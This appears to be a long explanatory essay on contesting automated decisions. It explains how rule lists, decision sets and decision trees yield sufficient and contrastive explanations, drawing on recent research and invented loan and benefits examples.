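Deletion is less predictable in sets whose rules lead to different outcomes. *A Novel Integration of Data-Driven Rule Generation and Computational Argumentation* (Rizzo, Verda and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to settle conflicts between such rules. Some programs count the training cases of each class that the applicable rules cover, and others give each rule a weighted vote. Suppose two rules for refusal, with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, apply to the same case as one rule for approval, with a weight of 0.6. The set refuses by 0.7 to 0.6. Deleting the rule with weight 0.3 reverses the decision, although the other rule for refusal still applies.

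The weights may also change. In the method Rizzo and colleagues use, a rule's weight depends partly on how its coverage and error rate compare with those of other rules for the same outcome. If the lender recalculates the weights after deleting a rule, decisions that did not use that rule can change.

### One case or every later case

If the lender accepts Dana's argument about the takeover, it can approve this one loan and leave the list unchanged. The next applicant whose employer has changed hands will then be refused for the same reason and have to make the same argument. The list will also no longer match what the lender does, because the exception isn't written down. Adding the exception to the list avoids both problems, but it changes decisions for people who took no part in the dispute.

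*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls these two possibilities local and global contestability. In earlier systems of this kind, a language model wrote new arguments for every case, so a correction applied only to that case. The paper's system, ArgEval, writes the arguments once and reuses them. Each argument has a condition that determines when it applies, but ArgEval weighs its arguments against each other, so it is not a rule-based classifier like the loan list.

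In ArgEval, a language model extracts the available options from policy documents, such as medical guidelines, and drafts arguments for and against each option. It also gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1 for its strength. For a particular case, the model extracts the relevant facts from a description, and a program removes the arguments whose conditions do not hold. A fixed formula then calculates how strongly the remaining arguments support each option.

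The formula first combines the arguments on each side. If the supporting arguments have strengths v₁, …, vₙ, their combined strength is

s = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

and the combined strength a of the attacking arguments works the same way. An option with base score b then ends up with b + (1 − b)(s − a) if support is at least as strong as attack, and b − b(a − s) otherwise. For example, take an option with a base score of 0.5, two supporting arguments of 0.6 and 0.5, and one attacking argument of 0.5. The support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the option scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. If a doctor successfully contests this and raises the attacking argument to 0.9, the score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, in this case and in every later case where the same arguments apply.

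Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients. The patients covered every combination of five characteristics, including age, general fitness and tumour location. The correct answers came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. These rules classed each treatment as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended" for each patient, which gave 3,240 answers.

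The researchers tested what contesting one case could achieve, using a version of ArgEval with middling performance that matched 80.1% of the answers. For one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, it correctly recommended a lower dose of radiotherapy. But it also ranked surgery and a higher dose, both unsuitable, above a suitable drug.

The two mistakes had different causes. ArgEval had arguments against the higher dose for elderly patients, but the arguments in favour outweighed them, so the researchers adjusted the scores on both sides. It also had the right arguments against surgery but did not apply them to a tumour in the thalamus, so the researchers rewrote the descriptions of two of the facts that the language model was meant to extract. In argumentation theory terms, the first repair concerned the strength of the arguments and the second concerned a premise.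 Both repairs carried over to later patients.

After these changes, ArgEval matched 87.8% of the answers, or about 250 more than before. The same language model, asked for its recommendations directly, also matched 87.8%. The contested case had a large effect partly because the repairs were relevant to many of the invented test patients, a third of whom had a tumour in the thalamus and half of whom were 75 or 85 years old. The researchers also knew the correct answers when they chose what to change, whereas a patient who contests a recommendation and the hospital that judges the complaint do not.

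Reusing general arguments can spread mistakes as easily as corrections. ArgEval matched between 44% and 88% of the answers, depending on its settings, and Dejl and colleagues think this is probably because a flaw in the general arguments affects every case that relies on them. Their definition of global contestability requires the changed system to do better on other cases. An institution that accepts a complaint would have to test whether it does, because a change that corrects one person's result may make someone else's wrong.

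Scores also allow a kind of correction that the loan list does not. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) start from the result a user wants and have an algorithm adjust the weights of the connections between arguments until the system produces it. This suits their example of film recommendations, where a user who cares more about acting than writing is entitled to recommendations that reflect that preference. For a loan, the method would find weights that get Dana approved but give no reason why those weights are right.

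### Editing the rules or learning them again

When an algorithm produced the rules, the lender can respond to a successful complaint by editing them or by rerunning the algorithm with the corrected case included. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni compare the two in *Learning to Contest Argumentative Claims* (2025). In their example, a program has learned from two past decisions that a bank lends to employed people without career breaks and that any leave counts as a break. Claudia, who had taken no leave, got a loan, and Bob, who had taken leave, did not. Jo, who is employed and took maternity leave, is refused a loan and contests the decision.

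The program adds an "unless" clause to the rule that counts leave as a break. It first records Jo by name as an exception, then searches for a general description to replace her name. Jo and Bob are both employed and have both taken leave, and the only recorded difference is that Jo's was maternity leave. The new exception therefore covers everyone on maternity leave, and Bob is still refused.

Jo's complaint has changed the rule for people she has never met, and which people it affected depended on what the bank happened to record. If the file had contained only her branch and not the reason for her leave, the program could have made an exception for customers of that branch.

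De Angelis and colleagues prove that editing the existing rules can satisfy any complaint that learning new rules from scratch can. The edited rules keep the right outcome for all the earlier examples. However, the method handles only complaints about decisions, and the researchers leave complaints about rules for later work. The method does not yet allow a complaint to contradict an earlier example, or an applicant to introduce a new fact, such as owning property. Being unable to contradict earlier examples would be a serious restriction for a lender whose past decisions were unfair, because those decisions are the examples that the program must preserve.

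Editing the rules is much faster than learning them from scratch. De Angelis and colleagues trained their program on six public datasets and then added ten new examples to each, one at a time. On the largest, a dataset about mushrooms, learning from scratch took roughly eight to ten minutes per new example, and editing took between 0.3 and 12 seconds. The two methods produced similar numbers of rules, but they aren't guaranteed to produce the same ones. Someone who isn't among the examples could therefore get a different decision depending on which method the lender chose.

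Relearning can change rules that nobody contested, because the rules in a list depend on each other. An algorithm that builds a list from the top chooses each rule to suit the cases that earlier rules left undecided. Without R1, the algorithm would also have to learn from the 120 people R1 used to refuse, and the best threshold for time in a job might no longer be one year. In De Angelis and colleagues' test on voting records, learning from scratch after the seventh new example reduced the number of rules from 2,233 to 2,229, so at least four rules had disappeared. Editing raised the number from 2,231 to 2,234.

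Of the two rearrest lists from Broward County, the one learned without sex as an input also had a wider age band for people with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would therefore be worse off under that list, because it would predict rearrest where the original list did not.

Editing avoids such surprises, but R3 and R4 then apply to cases that nobody designed or tested them for. Relearning the list may give the lender more accurate rules for these cases, but it would then have to run the old and new lists on the same applications to find out whose decisions had changed. With a deletion, the lender knows in advance that only the 120 people can be affected.

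### Arguments as training data

The idea of letting an objection to one case change learned rules is about twenty years old. In *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006) had an expert attach reasons to some of the cases from which a program learns, in the form "this outcome because of these facts". Their example uses three credit applications. Mrs Brown is rich, does not pay regularly and is blonde. Miss White is not rich, pays regularly and is blonde. Mr Grey is not rich, does not pay regularly and has grey hair. Mrs Brown and Miss White got credit, and Mr Grey did not.

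The rule "if blonde, approve" fits all three cases. To exclude it, the expert adds that Mrs Brown got credit because she is rich. The program must then learn at least one rule that applies to Mrs Brown and includes being rich as a condition. The expert comments on a single case and doesn't have to state a general rule about wealth and credit.

Možina and colleagues tested this on 2,400 invented claims for a fictional benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. They had generated the claims from six known conditions, so they could compare the learned rules with the true ones. Without any arguments, the program learned six rules and was 99% accurate. One rule refused the benefit to everyone over 89. The true conditions included no such limit, so a claimant aged 90 would have had a strong case against the model despite its accuracy. The learned rules also omitted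 the part of the law on distance to the hospital.

The researchers then repeatedly picked the case that the program most often got wrong, and an expert gave reasons for the correct outcome. After the expert explained that one inpatient's hospital was too far away, the program learned a rule about distance for inpatients, and the false rule about people over 89 disappeared, though nobody had mentioned age. A later argument about an outpatient produced the matching rule for outpatients and also rearranged the rules on social security contributions. These side effects brought the model closer to the law, but the expert had neither requested nor predicted them.

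Seven arguments raised the accuracy to 99.8%. Arguments also helped when past decisions were unreliable. With a fifth of the training outcomes replaced by random ones, accuracy was 92.0% with arguments and 88.7% without. Možina's later dissertation reports that the method did better than the ordinary version in every experiment, but that the experiments were too few for a valid statistical test.

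Unlike a complaints procedure, this method lets the program choose which cases need an argument, so it can only find mistakes that show up as wrong answers in its own data. The researchers stopped when no such cases were left. By then the model still refused anyone with savings above 2,900, although the true limit was 3,000. A claimant with savings of 2,950 would have been entitled to the benefit and could have pointed out the error, but had no way to object.

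## Is the path through a decision tree the reason for the decision?

A lender that uses a decision tree can explain a refusal by listing the conditions on the applicant's path through the tree. Suppose the lender refuses Dana a loan, and the path has three conditions: Dana has missed no payments, owns no home, and has been in the job for under a year. The payment record made no difference to the outcome, because the tree leads to a refusal for everyone who owns no home and is new in their job, whatever their payment record or income. A letter that copied out the path would still give Dana's good payment record as a reason for the refusal.

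### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

To separate the facts that settled a decision from those that merely lie on the path, logicians ask whether the decision would survive a change in them. Write κ(x) for the model's decision on a case x, and let v be the actual case, with the decision c. In the definitions that Izza and colleagues use, a set S of features is sufficient for the decision if

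for every possible case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c

If the facts in S stay fixed, the decision stays the same however the other facts change. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if it lost any of its members. It is "smallest" only in this sense, since the same case can have several sufficient reasons, and some may be longer than others. Dana's only sufficient reason is {home, job}, so the condition about missed payments is redundant.

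A contrastive explanation answers the question of why the decision was not a different one. A set Y of features can alter the decision if

for some possible case x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c

Again, the explanation is a minimal set of this kind. Dana has two such explanations, {home} and {job}, because either owning a home or having spent longer in the job would have led to approval.

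Omar's case shows how the two kinds of explanation are related. His file originally recorded a missed payment, a low income, no home and six months in the job. These facts gave two sufficient reasons for refusal: {missed payment, income}, from R1, and {home, job}, from R3. Each contrastive explanation takes one fact from each sufficient reason, so there were four: {missed payment, home}, {missed payment, job}, {income, home} and {income, job}.

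For any classifier, the contrastive explanations of a case are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its sufficient reasons, and vice versa. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any of its members would leave some set in the collection unhit.

Every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason. Otherwise, changing only the features in the contrastive explanation could alter the decision, even though keeping the features in the sufficient reason fixed guarantees the same decision. Conversely, any set S that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation is sufficient. If it were not, some other case would agree with the actual one on all of S but get a different decision. The features on which the two cases differ would then contain a contrastive explanation that shares no feature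 with S, which is a contradiction.

The theorem explains why Omar could disprove the missed payment and still not get the loan. His correction removed one sufficient reason for the denial but left the other intact. To get the loan by correcting facts, he had to correct at least one fact in each reason.

### Five conditions, two of which settle the outcome

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate redundancy with a small tree about tic-tac-toe, which an algorithm for finding optimal sparse trees had produced. The tree predicts whether player X has won (1) or not (0) from five squares of the board. Each feature is 1 if X holds the square: feature 1 is the centre, 2 the top left, 3 the bottom right, 4 the bottom left and 5 the top right. The tree works as follows:

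- If feature 1 is 1, predict 1. Otherwise, look at feature 2.
- If feature 2 is 0, look at feature 3. If that is also 0, predict 0; if it is 1, go on to feature 4.
- If feature 2 is 1, skip feature 3 and go straight to feature 4.
- If feature 4 is 1, predict 1. Otherwise, predict 1 if feature 5 is 1, and 0 if it is 0.

Take the case (0,0,1,0,1), in which X holds the bottom right and top right squares but none of the other three. The tree goes through all five features and predicts 1. Features 3 and 5 are enough for that prediction, however. To check this, keep both of them at 1 and try every combination of the other three:

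| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 4 | Path ends at | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | feature 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | feature 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | feature 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | feature 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | feature 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | feature 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | feature 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | feature 1 | 1 |

The prediction is 1 in all eight cases, so {3, 5} is sufficient. It is also minimal, because changing only feature 3 gives (0,0,0,0,1), changing only feature 5 gives (0,0,1,0,0), and the tree predicts 0 for both. These two changes are the contrastive explanations, {3} and {5}, and their only minimal hitting set is {3, 5}. The other three of the five conditions on the path are therefore redundant.

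Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives a sufficient reason for each of the tree's eight paths. Only two paths have no redundant conditions, and 11 of the 29 conditions across all eight are redundant.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev doubt that most people could find {3, 5} by looking at the tree. An error by Izza and colleagues, who use the same tree, supports this doubt. For the case (0,1,1,1,1), they list two sufficient reasons, {2, 4} and {3, 5}, and four contrastive explanations, including {2, 5}. But changing features 2 and 5 cannot alter the prediction, because the tree predicts 1 whenever features 3 and 4 are both 1. The case actually has four sufficient reasons, {2, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}, and two contrastive explanations, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. If specialists can make this mistake on a tree with eight paths, a loan applicant has little chance of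 working out the correct explanations from a larger one.

### Every feature on the path, one in the reason

Redundancy can be far greater than in the tic-tac-toe tree. Izza and colleagues prove that a path can use every feature when one would suffice. Suppose that a benefits office inspects any claim that has at least one of ten warning signs. A tree for this policy has to ask about the signs one at a time:

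- Sign 1? If yes, inspect. If no, ask about sign 2.
- Sign 2? If yes, inspect. If no, ask about sign 3.
- The questions continue in the same way up to sign 9.
- Sign 10? If yes, inspect. If no, do not inspect.

A claimant who has only sign 10 follows a path with ten conditions, nine of which are the absence of a warning sign. Sign 10 alone guarantees the inspection. In general, for the function

f(x₁, …, xₘ) = x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ

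the tree has a path with m features for which the sufficient reason has just one.

Reordering the questions does not help, because some claimant may have only the sign that comes last. The theorem covers any learning algorithm that produces an exactly correct tree for this function, even one that finds the smallest such tree. The redundancy comes from the tree format, in which a later question can be reached only through answers to earlier ones, whereas a decision set could include the rule "if sign 10, inspect".

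Izza and colleagues also show that trees without redundancy correspond to a narrow class of decision sets, in which no two rules overlap and no rule has an unnecessary condition. They expect such trees to be very rare in practice.

### How much redundancy learned models contain

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured how common redundancy is in models that three programs had learned from public datasets. Interpretable AI (IAI) and the older Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) learn trees, and IAI is designed to produce trees that people can interpret. CN2 learns decision lists. They ran IAI with maximum depths of six and eight, because deeper trees were harder to learn and not much more accurate.

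For each case, they began with the explanation a reader could copy from the model. For a tree, this was every condition on the path. For a list, it was the conditions of the rule that fired, plus the first failed condition of each earlier rule. A program then dropped conditions until a sufficient reason remained. Redundancy is the share of conditions dropped, so the tic-tac-toe path that shrinks from five conditions to two has a redundancy of 60%.

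On the worst datasets, the average redundancy across all cases reached about 60% for IAI trees and about 50% for CN2 lists, and it was even higher for ITI trees. Many datasets included cases with no redundancy, but in some individual explanations 80% or more of the conditions were redundant.

Tests by Izza and colleagues on 67 datasets give a better idea of how common redundancy typically is. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI trees and 46.9% of those in ITI trees had at least one redundant feature. The amount depended heavily on the data. An IAI tree for recognising handwritten digits had 61 paths and no redundancy. In a tree for a lending dataset, 73% of the 23 paths had redundant features, and on those paths an average of 25% of the features were redundant.

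Published trees have the same problem. Izza and colleagues list 24 examples from textbooks, surveys and research papers, some with only three paths, and every tree has a path with a redundant feature. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev examined a much larger tree, for diagnosing coronary artery disease, whose longest paths have 19 conditions. They could not get a machine-readable version, so they inspected it by hand. On one 19-condition path that ends in a diagnosis of the disease, at least 10 conditions were redundant. Izza and colleagues warn that such redundant conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

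### Does redundancy make the path a bad explanation?

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that decision trees and lists are not comprehensible. By their definition, a model is comprehensible only if a person can inspect it and find, without help from a program, a set of facts that is sufficient for the decision and includes no unnecessary ones. Defenders of readable models can reject that definition. Lipton's simulatability, for example, requires only that a person can work through the model's calculation, and the redundant conditions are part of that calculation.

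A path with redundant conditions is still correct. Marques-Silva accepts this but objects that the extra conditions draw attention to unnecessary facts, and that people can keep only a few items in mind. One could reply that this hardly matters in a small tree. Marques-Silva answers that if redundancy were acceptable, an explanation could list every feature of the case. That goes too far, because a path with three conditions is much more useful than a list of thirty facts. But the full list would also guarantee the decision, so a guarantee alone does not make a good explanation.

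The path also depends on how someone arranged the tree. Suppose the lender redraws its tree to check the home first and then the job, but still makes the same decision on every possible application. Dana's path now has only two conditions and no longer includes the good payment record. Omar's path changes from a missed payment and a low income to having no home and being new in the job. These two paths have no conditions in common, though neither contains a redundant one. His sufficient reasons are the same two sets under both trees, because they depend only on which decisions the model makes. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) acknowledges that trees with identical predictions can evaluate a case differently. Its method limits the number of steps, but the paper does not claim that the resulting paths are minimal explanations.

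A computer can easily remove redundancy from a path. The method of Izza and colleagues takes the features on the path one at a time and checks whether letting that feature vary would make a leaf with a different decision reachable. If so, it keeps the feature; if not, it drops the feature permanently. On the five-feature tic-tac-toe path, it drops features 1, 2 and 4 and keeps 3 and 5. The work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. Training an IAI tree took 70 seconds on average, and removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds, so a lender has little reason to send Dana the raw path.

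This shows that trees are still easy to explain, which Marques-Silva and Ignatiev themselves count in their favour. It gives less support to the claim that trees are self-explaining, because a separate program produces the shortened explanation. That explanation is therefore post-hoc, although unlike LIME's it comes with a proof that it is correct. Dana could repeat the check by hand on the lender's seven-path tree, but hardly on one with hundreds of paths.

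### Whether a shorter explanation is a better one

Sufficient reasons can be long. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) reports criticism that they are too restrictive and usually too big in practice. One response is to relax the guarantee and require only that the chosen facts lead to the same decision in, say, 95% of the cases that share them. This can shorten an explanation but makes it harder to compute. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) notes that a simple, fast algorithm can find an ordinary sufficient reason for a tree, and proves that no fast algorithm exists for the relaxed kind unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The same limit applies to finding the ordinary sufficient reason with the fewest facts.

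A case may also have a great many sufficient reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) constructs trees in which the number of sufficient reasons for one case grows exponentially with the number of features. With 19 features, a case can have 512 sufficient reasons, each containing ten facts. Omar's case has only two, but the lender can still choose which to cite. If it cites {home, job}, the letter is accurate and has no redundant condition, but Omar never learns that his file wrongly records a missed payment.

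The guarantee also covers every possible combination of facts, including some that may never occur. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, describes this as a possible criticism and points to methods that first work out which combinations are realistic. If all the lender's applicants earned below 30,000, for example, a missed payment alone would be a sufficient reason for refusal.

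For some readers, the range of each condition matters more than the number of conditions. Izza and colleagues discuss a tree that predicts rearrest for a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes. The absence of juvenile crimes is redundant, which leaves "two prior offences" and "aged 20". The conditions on the path, two or three prior offences and an age of 25 or under, are more informative. The offence range is still too narrow, because anyone of that age with more than three prior offences gets the same prediction. A defendant who wants to dispute a cutoff needs to know that the actual limits are at least two prior offences and an age of 25 or under, which a bare list of features does not include.

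### What the path costs someone who contests a decision

Suppose the five tic-tac-toe features were facts in a person's file, and a prediction of 1 meant a refusal. If the person suspected mistakes and had only the path to go by, they couldn't tell which facts the refusal depended on. Proving that facts 1, 2 and 4 were all wrong would not change it, but correcting either fact 3 or fact 5 would reverse it. With the coronary tree, a patient could dispute at least ten of the 19 findings without any chance of changing the diagnosis.

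A path can also leave out the facts that a person needs to dispute. For the case (0,1,1,1,1), the tree tests only features 1, 2 and 4. All three could be wrong and the prediction would still be 1, because features 3 and 5 guarantee it. Izza and colleagues set {3, 5} aside because, they argue, it offers little insight into why cases on that path get their prediction. This makes sense for someone studying the tree but is the wrong choice for someone contesting the decision, since both contrastive explanations, {2, 3} and {4, 5}, include a feature that is not on the path. Omar's path through the lender's original tree likewise included neither his home nor his job.

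Omar could have learned from the contrastive explanations which combinations of corrections could succeed. A tree has at most one such explanation for each path that leads to a different decision, so a program can list them all quickly. They don't show which facts in the file are false, and Omar would still have to prove that himself.

Dropping redundant conditions can also hide information. Suppose the lender's tree first split on the applicant's sex, and people with Dana's home and job situation were refused on both branches. Sex would then appear on Dana's path but not in the sufficient reason, so Dana could not tell from a letter giving only the sufficient reason that the lender uses sex at all. Dana might want to argue that a lender should not ask about it. The lender could reply, correctly on the logic alone, that the answer made no difference to this refusal.

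## What does a rule leave unsaid when rules are ordered or overlap?

A rule in a decision list can have too few conditions to guarantee its decision, whereas a path through a tree often has more than the decision needs. R3, the rule that refused Dana, has one condition, "under one year in the job". But a homeowner who started the same job on the same day would get the loan under R2, which is checked before R3. Dana's sufficient reason is therefore "under one year in the job and not a homeowner", and the second condition comes from R2, which did not fire.

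The unstated condition may be the one worth contesting. If Dana owned a flat but the lender's file omitted it, a letter quoting only R3 would give Dana no reason to check the file's record of home ownership. Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, give a more obvious example, a list for classifying animals: if it has feathers, it is a bird; else, if it has two legs, it is a chimpanzee. The second rule is absurd unless the reader remembers that it applies only to animals without feathers.

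### Completing a rule by hand

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe how a reader can fill in what is missing. The reader starts with the conditions of the rule that fired, then looks at each earlier rule with a different outcome and notes one condition that the case fails. Dana starts with her short time in the job, from R3. R1 also leads to refusal, so she can skip it. R2 leads to approval, and she fails its only condition, so she adds "not a homeowner".

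The facts collected this way always guarantee the decision. While they hold, no earlier rule with a different outcome can fire, so the same rule or an earlier one with the same outcome decides the case. On the loan list, the method also leaves no redundant conditions for any applicant.

On other lists the method can include an unnecessary fact, because it ignores the rules below the one that fired. Suppose the lender inserts a new rule just above R3, refusing anyone who has been in the job for under one year and lives outside the city. Dana lives outside the city, so the new rule fires, and the method gives three facts: the short job, the address and the lack of a home. But the address is redundant, because the lender would refuse Dana under R3 even with a city address. Dana can only notice this by reading past the rule that decided the case. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show the same thing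 in a list of seven rules and a default. One condition of the third rule is unnecessary because the fifth and sixth rules together catch every case that fails it.

The reader's choice of failed condition also matters. In another of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's lists, the second rule fires on a case that fails both conditions of the first. Picking either condition gives the reader four facts, but only one of the two choices lets the reader drop a fact. The list has only six rules and a default, yet Marques-Silva and Ignatiev mistakenly assign a case to the default rule when the fifth rule decides it.

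Their measurements of learned lists somewhat overstate the redundancy in a careful reader's explanations, because the explanations they measured included a failed condition from every earlier rule, even rules with the same outcome as the one that applied. For Dana, this would have added the good payment record from R1, which the method described above leaves out.

### Could any change of facts reverse the decision?

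In a decision tree, it is easy to check whether a different outcome is possible by looking for a leaf that has it. This is harder in a decision list, because a rule decides a case only if no earlier rule matches it. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, prove that no polynomial-time method can answer this question for every list unless P = NP.

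The proof turns a well-known hard problem into a decision list. The problem is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether a collection of either-or requirements can all hold at once. Take three yes-or-no facts, A, B and C, and three requirements: A or B; not A, or C; not B, or not C. Each requirement becomes a rule that refuses anyone who violates it:

- If not A and not B, refuse.
- Else, if A and not C, refuse.
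- Else, if B and C, refuse.
- Else, approve.

An applicant is approved only by violating none of the requirements, so approval is possible exactly when all the requirements can hold together. A fast way to check this for every list would therefore also be a fast method for SAT. In this example, someone with A and C but not B is approved. Someone with none of the three facts is refused under the first rule, and gaining only A leads to a refusal under the second. A reader can try all eight combinations of three facts, but 60 facts have more than a billion billion combinations.

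SAT is NP-complete. A proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and such a method would also quickly solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev extend the proof to the case where the list has already refused someone. Deciding whether any change of facts would alter that outcome is also NP-complete, because knowing one combination of facts that fails does not make it easy to find one that works.

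Finding one sufficient reason is also hard for decision lists, and no easier for decision sets. To confirm that certain facts guarantee a refusal, a reader has to check that the refusal rules together cover every possible combination of the remaining facts.

These results concern the worst case, and computers can readily analyse the lists that learning programs produce. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva split each of 72 datasets five ways and used CN2 to learn 360 lists with between 6 and 2,055 rules. For each list, a program built on a SAT solver looked for every sufficient reason and every contrastive explanation for every case in the dataset. It always finished within the 30-minute limit on a laptop, and a single explanation took a fraction of a second. A lender can therefore use such a program to find every minimal set of facts whose correction could reverse a refusal, but an applicant cannot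 do this by reading 2,000 printed rules.

The answers would also be fairly short, since contrastive explanations averaged at most 2.8 facts on any dataset, compared with up to 15.8 for sufficient reasons. An applicant looking for a mistake that matters would usually have only a few facts to check in each combination, though there could be 20 or more combinations.

Defenders of readable models can point out that the experiment excluded the short lists Rudin recommends. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva considered algorithms for sparse lists, including CORELS, but rejected them partly because they produce only "a couple of rules and a few literals" (conditions), too little to be of interest for the study. In the rearrest list from Broward County, all three rules before the default predict rearrest, so whichever one fires is a sufficient reason as printed, because no earlier rule can lead to a different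 outcome. A prediction of no rearrest needs just two facts, such as being 30 years old and having one prior offence. The hardness proof is a strong argument against expecting people to work out the reasons from long lists, but it has little force against a list this short.

### When two rules disagree

Rules in a decision set have no "else", so they carry no hidden conditions from the rules above them, but they can conflict. Two rules have negative overlap if they predict different outcomes and can both apply to one possible case. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) gives an example about whether someone will go on a date. The rules predict no date if there is a good show on television, no date on a weekday, and a date on a warm weekend. On a warm weekend with a good show on television, the first rule predicts no date and the last predicts a date. Changing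 the last rule's condition to "a weekend with a bad show on television" removes the conflict.

The definition covers possible cases as well as recorded ones. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that Lakkaraju and colleagues measured overlap only on the cases in their dataset. A rule set with no conflicts on those cases can still have one for a new applicant.

When rules conflict, the outcome depends on a tie-breaking method that is not part of either rule. Suppose the lender's rules refuse people who are new in their jobs and own no home, and approve people with a guarantor. Dana has a guarantor, so both rules apply. Of the past borrowers who met the refusal rule's conditions, 45 defaulted and 5 repaid. Of those with a guarantor, 40 defaulted and 160 repaid. Nobody belonged to both groups (again, the figures are invented).

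When both rules apply to Dana, a program that follows the more accurate one refuses the loan, because the refusal rule was correct for about 90% of the past borrowers it covered and the approval rule for about 80%. *Improving Predictions of Multiple Binary Models in ILP* explains that CN2, which can learn unordered rule sets as well as ordered lists, adds up the past cases covered by all the rules that apply. Here the totals are 85 defaults and 165 repayments, so CN2 approves the loan. Dana could read both rules and still not know which outcome to expect.

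Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, argue that ranking rules in this way makes a set behave like a list wherever its rules overlap. The approval rule then means "approve if there is a guarantor, unless a higher-ranked rule applies". They consider this worse than an ordinary list because the printed set shows neither the ranking nor which rules overlap. Of the 15 earlier methods in their comparison, four rank rules implicitly, using three different criteria.

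The lender's original two-rule set avoids such conflicts because both rules lead to refusal. In sets like this, the default decisions are the difficult ones to explain. The only explanation is that the applicant matched none of the rules, and it gets longer as rules are added.

Yang and van Leeuwen's method, TURS, allows rules to overlap but predicts probabilities instead of classes. When several rules apply, it calculates the probability from everyone who met the conditions of at least one of them. For Dana, that is 85 defaults among 250 borrowers, or 34%. The learning procedure favours sets whose overlapping rules give similar probabilities, so that each applicable rule is roughly right on its own.

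Yang and colleagues used TURS to estimate which patients would return to intensive care within a week of leaving it. TURS learned five rules, with an average of two conditions each, from 9,737 admissions to a Dutch hospital. One rule gives a risk of 22.3% for patients with high urea and fast breathing. Another gives 13.1% for patients who had frequent potassium tests and did not come from heart or chest surgery. A patient can meet both descriptions, so overlapping rules agree only approximately. About a third of the patients (3,220) met none of the five rules. The model gave them a default risk of 5.9%, close to the average for all patients, and the only reason for that estimate is that no rule applied to them.

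### How often learned rules overlap

Siala and colleagues worked out when a reader can take a rule from a decision set as an explanation without further analysis. A rule's conditions guarantee the decision if no rule with a different outcome can apply at the same time. If the whole set has no such conflicts, known as negative overlap, and the rule has no redundant condition, its conditions form a sufficient reason.

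They distinguish two sources of redundancy. A condition is locally redundant if the rule's other conditions already imply it. In one of their examples, only adults earn a salary, so "over 10 years old" adds nothing to "earns a salary". A condition is globally redundant if another rule with the same outcome covers the cases that fail it, much as R3 would still cover Dana at a city address.

The result about sufficient reasons needs a qualification, because the default rule can also make a condition unnecessary. Suppose a rule set approves homeowners with savings, refuses everyone who does not own a home, and approves everyone else by default. Owning a home is then enough for approval, so savings are not part of the sufficient reason, even though no other explicit rule approves homeowners without them.

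Siala and colleagues tested whether learned models meet these requirements, using 127 decision sets from Orange, a general data-mining toolkit, and 180 from Boomer, a program that learns large groups of rules. For each pair of rules with different outcomes, a solver checked whether both could apply to the same case. On average, about 50% of such pairs overlapped in the Orange sets and 99% in the Boomer sets.

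Boomer's rules overlap by design, because it uses boosting, which gets its accuracy by combining many rules that apply to the same case. Siala and colleagues expected the 99% figure, and it isn't a defect in the program, but it does mean that quoting one of Boomer's rules as the reason for a decision would be misleading. The Orange figure is more troubling, because people do read those rules one at a time. The rules probably overlap partly because they are short. Even the longest rule in an Orange set typically had about three conditions, and short rules about different features can easily apply together, as when a person who is new in a job also has a guarantor.

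These percentages count pairs of rules, not people. The solver excluded contradictions within a single feature, such as a length of exactly 17 that is also over 30, but not unrealistic combinations of different features, so some of the overlaps may apply to no real person. Lakkaraju and colleagues reported the share of cases that the default or the tie-breaker decided in their own sets, which better indicates how many people such gaps and conflicts affect.

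Trees have the opposite problem: their paths never overlap, but they contain redundant conditions, which the Orange sets almost entirely lacked. Siala and colleagues compared classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used library that grows trees greedily, with trees from IAI, which searches for optimal ones:

| | scikit-learn | IAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trees tested | 196 | 177 |
| Trees with a globally redundant condition | 175 | 135 |
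| Average share of globally redundant conditions in those trees | 33% | 10% |
| Average number of paths | 35 | 17 |

Siala and colleagues conclude that optimal trees tend to have less redundancy. Size may explain part of the difference, since the IAI trees had half as many paths and the researchers allowed the scikit-learn trees to grow deeper.

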